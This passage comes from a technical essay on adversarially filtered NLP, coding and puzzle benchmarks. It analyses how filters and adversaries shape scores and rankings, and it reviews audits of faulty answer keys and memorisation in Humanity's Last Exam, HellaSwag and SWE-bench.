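The most serious problem is that the score depends on how the filter is built. RoBERTa scored 72.1% instead of 62.6% when the most predictable examples were removed in a single pass with a single model, keeping the same number of examples. It scored 71.4% when BERT supplied the fixed descriptions, and 78.9% when an older, weaker model did. There is no basis in the method for treating any one of these scores as RoBERTa's real ability. The 92.6% remains a sound estimate for new sentence pairs collected the way SNLI was, and 62.6% is an estimate for new pairs that this filter would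 keep.

### Better results on other tests

On some outside tests, the model trained on filtered data did better than the other model, even though it had scored 62.6% and the other 92.6%. One might expect the opposite if the filtered score measured ability.

The clearest case is HANS, a test built to catch models that rely on overlapping words. Such a model will conclude from "The nurse thanked the driver" that the driver thanked the nurse, because the same words appear in both sentences. A second type of HANS question exploits strings of neighbouring words: "The man behind the children laughed" contains the string "the children laughed" but does not entail it. The third uses complete grammatical units within the premise. Le Bras and colleagues tested RoBERTa on the cases where the right answer is "not entailed", with these results:

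| Type of HANS question | Full SNLI (550,000) | Random subset (182,000) | Filtered set (182,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Neighbouring words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Grammatical units | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

The model trained on the filtered third of SNLI beat the model trained on all of it, by 18 points on the second type. Filtering therefore lowered the score on SNLI and raised it on HANS, but the two results come from filters of different strength. The 62.6% on SNLI comes from a strict filter that kept 92,000 examples, while the HANS scores come from a milder one that kept 182,000, chosen partly to let the models see more of the task. The paper does not give an SNLI score for the milder filter, so it does not show both changes in the same model.

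HANS is also a favourable test for AFLite because it targets the kind of shortcut that a filter is likely to remove. The scores cover only "not entailed" cases, so a model that simply gave that answer more often would also improve on them. Results varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points for the filtered model on the third type.

The benefit was smaller or absent on other tests. In seven categories of test questions, such as logic, world knowledge and typing errors, the model trained on filtered data scored within about 3 points of the model trained on the full data, ahead in four categories and behind in three. The team also tested both models on Adversarial NLI, whose questions people wrote to fool a model, after training them further on that task. The model first trained on filtered SNLI led by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points in the dataset's three rounds.

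The results were different for image classification. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet down to 40% of its size and trained EfficientNet-B7, then a leading image classifier, on the remainder. The model scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are very difficult for image classifiers, against 8.5% after training on a random subset of the same size and 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet. Filtering was slightly better than random selection, but keeping all the images improved the score far more. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that losing data hurts language models less because they have already learned from large amounts of text, whereas these image classifiers were trained from scratch.

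A claim that filtering improves generalisation needs a stated baseline. Models trained on the filtered set scored clearly higher on HANS and slightly higher on ImageNet-A than models trained on a random subset of the same size. Compared with models trained on the full data, they scored higher on HANS but 10 points lower on ImageNet-A.

### Training on questions written to defeat a model

A filter can only select from existing questions. Another way to get hard training data is to have people write new questions, showing them a model's answers as they write and rewarding them for questions the model gets wrong. Both methods raise the issue of whether a model becomes better in general when trained on questions that another model got wrong.

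In 2021, Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions either in the ordinary way or with the aim of fooling a model, and then trained models on each collection. The models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied set of tests from other sources. The random assignment rules out the possibility that better writers had chosen the harder job.

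That study collected a single round of questions. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few, and ran 20. Their workers wrote hypotheses about ten paragraphs from old books. One group wrote without a model, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, and other workers confirmed the labels of roughly 7,000 to 7,700 of them. The adversarial groups' data included hypotheses that had failed to fool the model, so the selection was less severe than a strict filter.

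The models were tested on nearly 1,000 questions that researchers had written about the same paragraphs without a model to defeat. For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate model. By the twentieth round, data from the group with the continually retrained model produced the best accuracy, 84.4%. That was 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for ordinary data. The final differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%.

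Wallace and colleagues attribute the reversal to variety. The hypotheses written against a changing model used a wider range of words and more complex sentences, and repeated one another less. They also contained fewer clues of the kind found in SNLI. A model given only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on them, compared with 75.4% on the ordinary ones. Varied, difficult examples may be hard to learn from when there are few of them, but a large collection covers more of the task.

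The advantage did not extend far beyond the ten paragraphs. On HANS and part of MultiNLI, all three final models did about as well as each other and the model the experiment started from. The advantage also shrank when the team trained ALBERT, a newer language model, on the three collections. ALBERT scored 83.1% with the ordinary data and 85.8% with the data written against the changing model. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each to collect, but the team still considered them better value.

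Kaushik's and Wallace's results conflict less than they appear to, because neither found a general improvement on tests from other sources, and Kaushik found a loss. Wallace's 20 rounds did improve performance on ordinary questions about familiar material, which Kaushik's single round had not done.

### Training on the easy examples

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, propose reversing the experiment by training on what a filter would discard and testing on what it would keep. They argue that this is a better test of robustness because a filter never removes every shortcut, and nobody can tell whether a high score on filtered data depends on the subtle ones that remain. If the training set is full of known shortcuts and the test set contains examples where those shortcuts fail, a model must learn something else to do well.

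Three methods, each using a small version of RoBERTa, sorted the examples into easy and hard sets. The first counted an example as hard if the model had little confidence in the right answer throughout training. The second did the same with a model that saw only part of the input. The third grouped similar examples and counted an example as hard if its label was unusual for its group. Between 79% and 87% of the training examples, depending on the dataset, were in the easy set.

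On MultiNLI, a larger RoBERTa trained on the full data scored 90.4% on the ordinary test set and 71.9% on the hard test examples found by grouping. When trained only on easy examples, it averaged 88.4% on the ordinary test set across the three sorting methods, but scored 50.5% on that hard set. On QQP, a duplicate-question recognition task, the corresponding hard score fell from 73.5% to 31.3%. Training on a random subset of equal size caused almost no loss on either dataset, so the drops came from leaving out the hard examples.

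RoBERTa got 56.5% of the "not entailed" cases in HANS right after training on all of MultiNLI, but 2.9% after training on the easy part alone. Since removing easy examples with AFLite had raised HANS scores, both experiments suggest that models learn something from hard examples that they do not learn from easy ones, and that a 2-point change on an ordinary test can conceal this difference.

Putting 20% of the hard examples back closed about half the gap on the hard test, averaged over models trained on the same easy data, but further additions helped much less. Filtering can increase the share of rare examples in a dataset, but it cannot add examples that the dataset lacks. Filtering the easy set again, to keep the third of its examples on which the model's confidence varied most, raised the MultiNLI hard score only from 50.5% to 51.4%.

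Like any score on filtered data, the hard test scores partly reflect how the examples were selected. On ANLI (Adversarial NLI), RoBERTa trained on the full data scored 14.8% on the examples that the confidence method had marked as hard, less than half of what guessing would give. A very low score was expected because the method selected those examples using a smaller model related to RoBERTa. Some of the labels may also be wrong.

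### Plotting accuracy against difficulty

A single average cannot show whether a model trained on hard examples has improved on them, become worse at easy ones, or both. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, therefore plot a model's accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. They measure the difficulty of an example by how many other models get it wrong. If $p(h)$ is the share of test examples at difficulty $h$, and $a(h)$ is the model's accuracy on them, then

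$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_h p(h)\,a(h).$$

The keep-rate formula is the case of this with two levels, kept and removed. If a builder makes a test harder only by changing the shares $p(h)$, and chooses at random among examples of equal difficulty, the curve $a(h)$ stays the same. Weighting the curve measured on the hard test by the original shares then gives the model's score on the original data without testing it there.

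The team checked this on three collections of small images. They built a harder version of each by taking half its examples at random and the other half from the most difficult available, then trained new networks on both versions. For CIFAR10, which has photographs of ten kinds of object, they used a convolutional network, a design suited to images, and a plain network of about the same size:

| Network and training data | Held-out score on data of the same kind | Score on original data | Original score estimated from the curve |
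|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, original data | 77.1% | 77.1% | |
| Convolutional, harder data | 69.1% | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| Plain, original data | 43.2% | 43.2% | |
| Plain, harder data | 26.6% | 33.8% | 33.6% |

Both networks seem to get worse when trained on the harder data, the convolutional network by 8 points and the plain network by 17. The convolutional network's drop comes almost entirely from the harder test, since its accuracy on the original photographs hardly changed. The plain network lost 9 points on the original photographs, and the harder test accounts for another 7. The curves show that models trained on harder data tended to improve on the most difficult images and decline on easier ones, especially when the builders had also removed the easiest images from training.

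This is direct evidence that a held-out score on hard examples can understate performance on the source pool, here by 7 or 8 points. It also shows that the understatement can be corrected. In these two cases, the corrected estimates were within 0.3 points of the actual score on the source pool.

The correction assumes that examples are chosen at random within each difficulty level. In one version of the experiment, the builders broke this assumption by also balancing the number of each type of object among the hard examples. The estimate for the plain network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, was then 78.8%, while the true score was 75.0%. Selecting questions that an adversary gets wrong violates the assumption more severely, because the choice among equally difficult questions then depends on that adversary's particular weaknesses. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues say that the original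 score cannot be recovered when nobody knows how the selection changed the mix within each level.

### Language models trained by difficulty

RoBERTa and these image networks are far smaller than current models and learn differently. Two studies from 2025 retrained newer language models on examples sorted by difficulty and reached different conclusions about the hard ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took six benchmarks of mathematics, science and reasoning, and collected the answers that more than 4,000 language models had given to each. They estimated difficulty with a method from educational testing, in which a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

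$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

The method fits all the abilities and difficulties together. The resulting difficulties were only weakly related to human measures such as school grade. The team then divided each benchmark into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

Training mostly helped on groups similar in difficulty to the training data. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning problems, training a 14-billion-parameter model on the hardest groups reduced its accuracy on easier ones. Kordi and colleagues conclude that good results on very hard benchmarks do not guarantee good results on easy questions.

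This matters for the usual rule that a filtered score understates ability on the source pool, because training on the kept questions could narrow a model's advantage on the removed ones. It need not reverse that advantage, since a model can lose several points on easy questions and still score higher on them than on hard ones. The training sets were also small, ranging from about 76 questions (a tenth of the smallest benchmark) to about 1,200 (a tenth of the largest), and the models made five passes through them.

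Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found much stronger evidence for training on hard data. They trained models by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward for correct answers. Before training, they measured each model's pass rate on every training problem. They then compared training on the hardest tenth of the problems with training on the easiest tenth, a tenth of medium difficulty and a random tenth. They tested the models on unfiltered problems that were not in the training data.

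GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the hardest tenth of them raised its accuracy by 34.2 points, compared with 29.5 for a random tenth and 3.5 for the easiest. Choosing hard problems therefore added less than 5 points over choosing at random. For two larger models, the hardest tenth beat a random tenth by 4.6 and 1.1 points. The advantage was bigger on some puzzles about tracking swapped objects, but the training pool there had only 125 problems, so a tenth was about a dozen. The paper also reports that only the hardest subset improved results on a 2025 mathematics competition, from 33.3% to 40.0%, which is one more correct answer on a 15-question test.

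The training methods may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues trained models to reproduce given answers, so a model learns a wrong answer from any problem in the hardest group that has a wrong answer key. In Pikus and colleagues' method, a model learns from a problem only when some of its attempts succeed and others fail. If the key is wrong, usually no attempt is rewarded and the model learns nothing from the problem. The two studies also define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues used the results of thousands of models, while Pikus and colleagues used those of the model about to be trained. Neither study shows that training on a tenth of the data, however chosen, works better across the full range of difficulty than training on all of it.

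### The missing training scores

The 30-point fall on SNLI is not a generalisation gap, because both 92.6% and 62.6% are held-out scores. Le Bras and colleagues report no training scores. The gap on filtered examples would be about 32 points if RoBERTa got 95% of its 92,000 filtered training examples right, but only about 2 points if it got 65% right, in which case it had memorised very little. Either is conceivable, since RoBERTa went through the SNLI examples only three times. EfficientNet went through its ImageNet training examples 350 times, so the amount of memorisation could be very different there.

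The other studies also base their conclusions on held-out data. Kordi and colleagues leave out each model's result on the group it trained on, because that would test the model on its own training examples. Pikus and colleagues come closer to a training score by counting the steps at which some of a model's attempts at a problem succeeded and others failed. For Qwen3-4B on the hardest GSM8K problems, this was 34% of steps. The count does not show whether the attempts at each of the other steps all succeeded or all failed, so it cannot be used to calculate the training reward.

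Reif and Schwartz wanted to find the examples that a model could solve from part of the input, such as the hypothesis alone. For held-out examples, they checked which ones the model got right. This would not work on the training examples, because by the end of training the model was likely to fit nearly all of them, including those it had no legitimate way to solve from the partial input. So for the training examples they used the model's average confidence over the whole course of training.

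## Experiments that change the adversary, and audits of what survives

RoBERTa's score on filtered SNLI ranged from 62.6% to 78.9% depending on how Le Bras and colleagues built the filter. A filtered score therefore depends on the adversary as well as on the model being tested. Phang and colleagues studied this dependence by filtering the same test questions separately with each of 18 models. Other researchers have checked the questions in well-known benchmarks one by one, and found many that had a wrong reference answer, more than one right answer, or faulty automatic tests.

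### Eighteen adversaries

The 18 models came out between 2018 and 2021 and have at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They include several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that was among the strongest of its time. One copy of each model was trained on a small part of the training data and served as the adversary, producing the numerical descriptions of examples that AFLite uses. Another copy was trained on all the training data and evaluated on the resulting tests.

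Phang and colleagues filtered only the validation questions, which they used as the test set. They trained the filter's classifiers on training examples alone, then removed any validation question that at least 75% of the classifiers answered correctly. With most adversaries, the first round removed more than half the questions. They applied this filter to SNLI, MultiNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA (about everyday personal stories) and SocialIQA (about social situations).

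None of the models had trained on the validation questions, so memorisation could not raise their scores. Their training data was the same whichever filter was used, so any fall in their scores came from filtering the test. On the full MultiNLI validation set, most models scored between 80% and 90%, and the best scored 90.8%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%. Guessing gives about 33%.

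Stronger adversaries lowered scores on all four datasets, but much less on the two commonsense tests, where most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suggest that these tests were harder to begin with, so the filter's simple classifiers found fewer easy questions to remove. The weakest models, however, did slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversary became stronger. This may be because a weak adversary relies on crude shortcuts, so its filter keeps questions where those shortcuts give the wrong answer. Other weak models use the same shortcuts and score below chance on these questions, whereas a strong adversary answers them correctly and its filter removes them.

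### Rankings that depend on the adversary

People mostly use benchmarks to compare models, so a filter that lowered every score equally would do little harm. Phang and colleagues found that the ranking of the 18 models depended on the adversary. On SNLI and MultiNLI, strong adversaries heavily reordered the models. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, models that did well on the unfiltered questions still tended to rank above those that did badly, though the exact order varied.

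Some of this is probably noise. With strong adversaries, the scores on MultiNLI all fell between about 35% and 45%. If 1,000 questions had survived (an invented figure), each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, while 18 models spread evenly over that range would be only 0.6 points apart. Their order would depend a lot on chance even if the filter treated them all alike. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a filter as capable as the models would leave only questions on which every model performs at chance.

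When a model took a test filtered by its own pretrained base, it almost always fell in the rankings, usually by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. Noise cannot explain this pattern, because a random reshuffle would have moved some of the weaker models up.

The adversary and the model taking the test started from the same pretrained model but were trained separately, so part of what makes a question hard for a model must come from its pretraining. A developer who trains a new version of the adversary should therefore expect an unusually low score. The drop in score could be quite different for current frontier models, since Phang and colleagues tested no large generative models such as GPT-3.

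Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool BERT-large in the first round and RoBERTa-large in the second and third. They trained models on SNLI and MultiNLI, without any ANLI data, and tested them on each round. About half the models performed at chance on the first round, while the stronger ones did clearly better. On the later rounds, most models performed at chance, only the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-large scored well below chance.

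A score below chance is a sign of selection. A model that merely lacked the necessary skill would be right about a third of the time, but the writers had looked for questions that led RoBERTa-large to a particular wrong answer. The new copy often gave the same wrong answer, although its training data differed from the original adversary's, which had included ANLI questions from earlier rounds. Regression to the mean was evidently too weak to bring the score back up to chance.

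There is less evidence on questions written by people than on filtering, because only two of the 18 models had also served as adversaries for the writers. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a range of models on an adversarial dataset and not judging its difficulty by the adversary's score.

### Less agreement about the answers

For SNLI and MultiNLI, five people had labelled each validation question, and the datasets include all five labels. The official answer is the one that at least three of them chose. Phang and colleagues used these labels to check whether people agreed less about the surviving questions. Some of their results, with the adversaries in order of strength:

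| Adversary | Its accuracy on full MultiNLI | Agreement on surviving MultiNLI questions | Agreement on surviving SNLI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| MiniBERTa (weakest) | 60.2% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-base | 82.7% | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3 large (strongest) | 90.8% | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Agreement cannot fall below 60%, because the datasets include only questions on which at least three of the five people agreed. 73.2% is therefore low, and it means that many of the surviving questions had an official answer that only three or four people had chosen. Agreement was about 90% on the questions that the filter removed in its first round, whichever adversary it used.

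The labels do not show whether the contested questions are hard, ambiguous or simply mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues leave this open. Disagreement can hardly account for the whole drop in scores, though. On the questions that survived the strongest adversary, a single annotator still matched the official answer 73% of the time, while no model got more than 45% right. (The comparison slightly flatters the annotators, whose own votes helped to decide the official answer.)

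This matters for training scores too. If three people out of five chose an answer, another five might well choose a different one, so a model that reaches 100% on a training set with such labels has learned some answers that a second panel would not confirm. Bowman and Dahl describe a related problem with real disagreements, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some pedants and regulators say yes. A model can learn from the training set how annotators usually vote on such cases, and then match the majority more often than any individual person does. Its score rises on both training and held-out questions, even though it understands the sentences no better.

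### The argument against filtered tests, and a reply

Bowman and Dahl had made a general case against filtered benchmarks earlier in 2021. They consider a benchmark valid if a clear improvement on it carries over to any other reasonable test of the same task. Choosing questions that an adversary fails does not ensure this. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test made up entirely of those mistakes, however good the model was.

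Bowman and Dahl's main worry is that a filter removes whole skills from a test. Suppose that a third of the questions in a reading test depend on negation, and the adversary answers them all correctly, so the filter removes them. A new model that ignores the word "not" would lose nothing on the filtered test, although it would fail a third of the original one. Bowman and Dahl add that a developer could exploit this by pretraining a model on text that the adversary had never seen, so that the two would make different mistakes.

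The experiments by Phang and colleagues support part of this argument. If a model falls in the ranking because a related model did the filtering, an unrelated model rises without being any better. But Phang and colleagues did not examine which skills the surviving questions require, so their results are not direct evidence that filtering removes skills from the benchmark. Bowman is an author of both papers, so they are not independent.

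Some of Bowman and Dahl's own figures support a statistical case for filtering, which is a cheap way to avoid paying for questions that no longer distinguish between models. They estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same proportion of a model's errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions, because both models answer nearly all of them correctly. By their optimistic estimate, a set of 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

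Phang and colleagues think adversarial tests can still be useful, and suggest two changes. The first is to filter with several models, or to weight questions by which adversaries get them wrong. This would penalise any single model less and might make the rankings more stable. The second is to collect more human labels for the contested questions and score a model on how well it predicts the distribution of human answers. They concede that the first change would take a lot of resources and would not fix the contested labels, because filtering with any of their adversaries favoured contested questions.

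The reply therefore depends on whether the official answers are correct. Using several adversaries can reduce the unfairness to any one model, but it increases the share of surviving questions that survive because their official answer is wrong. A builder who adds adversaries also has to check the answers more carefully.

Bowman and Dahl would keep unfiltered benchmarks for routine use and add occasional competitions in which people try to write valid questions that each of several systems gets wrong. The competitions would measure how hard it is to find such questions for each system. They would avoid the bias that Phang and colleagues found, because no system would be scored on a fixed set of questions chosen because it had failed them.

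### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* used several models as adversaries and rejected an exact-answer question if any of them solved it. A multiple-choice question could go forward if only one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Human reviewers then cut the remaining questions to the 2,500 in the finished exam.

The organisers warn that small differences between scores near zero mean little, because models' answers vary between runs. The lowest and highest scores in their paper, 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 13.4% for its o3-mini, are also hard to compare because GPT-4o was one of the adversaries, while o3-mini came out later. Some of the gap may reflect the disadvantage that Phang and colleagues measured, though o3-mini is also much better at multi-step reasoning.

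In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human review and AI analysis, it estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse blamed the incentives for contributors, who needed questions that models would get wrong.

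Some questions achieved this with a trick. In the short forum discussion *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus complains of "gotchas" and quotes a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Laboratories have made only a handful of its atoms, and chemists expect it would be a solid at room temperature. A model that named the rarest natural noble gas would be marked wrong, and the question would survive the filter.

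An error rate of 29% could arise even if contributors were careful. About 13,000 of some 70,000 attempts, or 19%, got past the models. If these included every question with a wrong answer, and human review then removed good and bad questions in equal proportion, an error rate of about 5% among the submissions would have been enough to produce the 29%. The calculation is rough, because one question could account for several attempts and chemistry and biology may differ from other subjects.

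The organisers later did their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. The organisers' figure is therefore close to FutureHouse's when the standard for a disputed answer is similar. Even 18% is high for a test on which a few points can decide which model ranks first. FutureHouse has released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks, and *HLE-Verified* has published corrections for the whole exam.

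Scores have since risen by more than 40 points, which is far too much to be the kind of noise that the organisers warned about. On a 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score on *Humanity's Last Exam* at 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Both models now have newer versions. These scores are still too low for wrong answer keys to reveal memorisation. If 18–29% of the keys were wrong throughout the exam, a perfect solver would score 71–82%, so a model could have reached 55% by reasoning, memorisation or both.

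### HellaSwag six years on

HellaSwag's wrong endings were filtered using BERT as the adversary. *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the dataset still measures common sense now that models are much stronger.

In their simplest experiment, they deleted the question and asked ten language models which of the four possible endings was most likely. On average, 68% of the models' choices were the same as with the full question. Replacing the question with meaningless filler text gave similar results. Guessing would score 25%, but the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 scored about 62% and 65% without the question, and 84% and 87% with it, when the ending assigned the highest probability was counted as the model's answer.

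HellaSwag was built to remove this shortcut, which BERT had used on SWAG. Its filter removed the clues that BERT could detect, but later models detect others. Filtering therefore seems to protect a benchmark only until models can detect more than the adversary could. One of the clues left in HellaSwag is probably length. Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of questions right when the correct ending was the longest, but 59% when a wrong ending was.

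Memorisation could also explain high scores without the question. HellaSwag's creators never released the answers to its test set, so people routinely use the public validation set, whose endings may be in a model's training data. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because models also repeated their wrong choices without the question, and a model that had memorised the answers would not do that. The argument is stronger for the small models, where 23–41% of all choices were the same wrong ending with and without the question. For the two large models the figure was only 3–12%, so memorisation could explain more of the agreement between their choices with and without the question.

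The team also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to assess all 10,042 validation questions. It flagged the following problems, among others:

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Question text is ungrammatical | 39.7% |
| Another ending is as good as the official one | 21.1% |
| All endings are implausible | 4.1% |
| Official answer is wrong | 3.7% |

Most of these problems were more common in the third of the dataset that came from video captions, where 95.7% of the questions were ungrammatical. The figures depend on the judgement of one model, Claude. Its instructions identified the official answer, which may have made it less likely to report problems.

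Wrong answer keys are rarer here than in *Humanity's Last Exam*, probably because of how the filter worked. The official ending of each question is real text, and the filter selected only the wrong endings, favouring those that a classifier could not distinguish from the real one. Endings that also fit the situation were therefore likely to be selected. This should produce more questions with two good answers than questions with a wrong key, which is consistent with the observed rates of 21.1% for the former and 3.7% for the latter. Every model's score rose when the team also accepted the endings that Claude judged equally good.

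Chizhov and colleagues then removed every question with one of these problems. They also removed questions whose endings differed too much in length and questions that at least seven of their ten models could answer from the endings alone. They released the remaining 1,525 questions (15.2%) as GoldenSwag. The large models scored higher on it than on HellaSwag, and the small models scored lower.

Two kinds of filtering probably had opposite effects on scores. Removing unfair questions helps a model that can reason about the situation, while removing questions that the endings give away hurts a model that relied on those clues. The small models also scored below chance on GoldenSwag when given only the endings, partly because the same ten models were used to choose which questions to remove. A test with new models would measure the remaining clues more fairly.

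### Coding problems that models fail

SWE-bench tests software engineering with problems taken from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request along with the code, and has to write a change. Hidden tests from the developers' own change determine whether the model succeeded. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of the problems, and published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that passed.

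OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audited only the 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Although the benchmark's 500 problems were not chosen because a model failed them, this subset is in effect a filtered set with o3 as the adversary, and the audit shows what such a set contains.

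At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, which corresponds to 82 of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description did not mention. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that gave the function another name failed.
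- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI did not audit the remaining 362 problems in the same way, so the two groups cannot be compared directly. If the 362 were just as faulty, about 215 of them would have serious faults, even though o3 solved them all consistently. That is hard to believe, because the most common fault is a test that rejects correct solutions. A harder version of the benchmark made from the 138 would have consisted mostly of defective problems, despite three expert reviews of each. A stricter filter that kept only the problems o3 never solved could have left an even higher proportion of defective ones, because o3 sometimes solved some of the 138.

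The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. If they were all impossible, an honest model could score at most 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so there would have been less than three points left to gain.

Some models had passed problems that they should have failed. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about 6 points on the whole benchmark. In one, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the release notes for Django, a widely used web framework. The problem did not contain the information needed to pass, so the model probably had it from training, as when a model reproduces the wrong answers in a faulty answer key. Lucky guesses at a name could account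 for some of the 31.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and up to 15 turns to draw information out of three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the developers' original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the fix from the problem's identification number alone.

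These examples show that the models had trained on some of the material. OpenAI does not report how many problems each model had memorised, and a model that can recite a fix when questioned did not necessarily use it during the test. OpenAI did find evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, because they had learned details that the tests required but the descriptions omitted. Memorisation can therefore help most on faulty problems, and selecting problems that a model fails concentrates them. A model trained on such a selection could raise its training score considerably by memorising what each test requires, but would learn little that helps with other code.

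OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time an automated filter searched all 731 public problems for likely faults and flagged 286. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%).

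The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that failed all 200 broken problems could have scored at most 72.6%, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of them. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The agents considered this the main fault in 4.1% of all problems, and the human reviewers in 9.4%. Other broken problems may have been unfair but guessable, or familiar from training, although OpenAI had reported in February 2026 that contamination was rarer in this benchmark and that no model had recited a complete fix. A count of faulty problems therefore gives only a rough ceiling on honest scores, and the 83.6% ceiling for SWE-bench Verified is probably too low. To infer memorisation from a high score, an auditor has to establish which faulty problems a model could have passed without having seen the answer.

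## Puzzle levels filtered by an agent or a solver

Many of the language questions that models fail have faulty answer keys. Puzzle games mostly avoid this problem because the rules determine whether a solution is correct. A program can also generate millions of puzzles, so researchers can compare one model's results on filtered and unfiltered puzzles from the same source. The best-documented case is Boxoban, a collection of levels for the game Sokoban.

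### The Boxoban levels

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small grid of walls and floor and tries to push every box onto a target. The player can push a box only if the square beyond it is free, and cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner cannot be moved again, so one careless move can make a level impossible to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018), in *An investigation of Model-free planning*, released about 1.5 million levels, each a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes and four targets:

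| Difficulty | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 450,000 | 50,000 | none |
| Hard | 3,332 levels with no split | | |

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) describes how a team at Google DeepMind made the unfiltered, medium and hard sets. The unfiltered levels come straight from a level generator. To make the medium set, the team trained a small neural network by reinforcement learning until it solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels, gave the network ten attempts at each, and kept the ones it never solved. For the hard set, they trained a larger network on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They ran it on a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that it failed to solve in ten attempts, so both networks had failed ten times on every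 hard level.

Both adversaries are DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) networks, a recurrent design that keeps a memory between moves. The adversary for the hard set, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. The adversary for the medium set, DRC(1,1), has one layer and runs through it once. The team reset its memory before every move, so it could not carry a plan from one move to the next.

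A level is much less likely to survive ten attempts by luck than to survive one. If the attempts are independent, a level that the adversary solves half the time has about a 0.1% chance of surviving, and one that it solves a tenth of the time has a 35% chance. Most survivors should therefore be levels that this adversary rarely or never solves.

The paper does not give the share of generated levels that were kept, but its figures imply an upper limit. The adversary fails 5% of unfiltered levels on a single attempt, so it can fail at most 5% of them ten times in a row. The team must therefore have generated at least about 10 million levels to get 500,000 medium ones.

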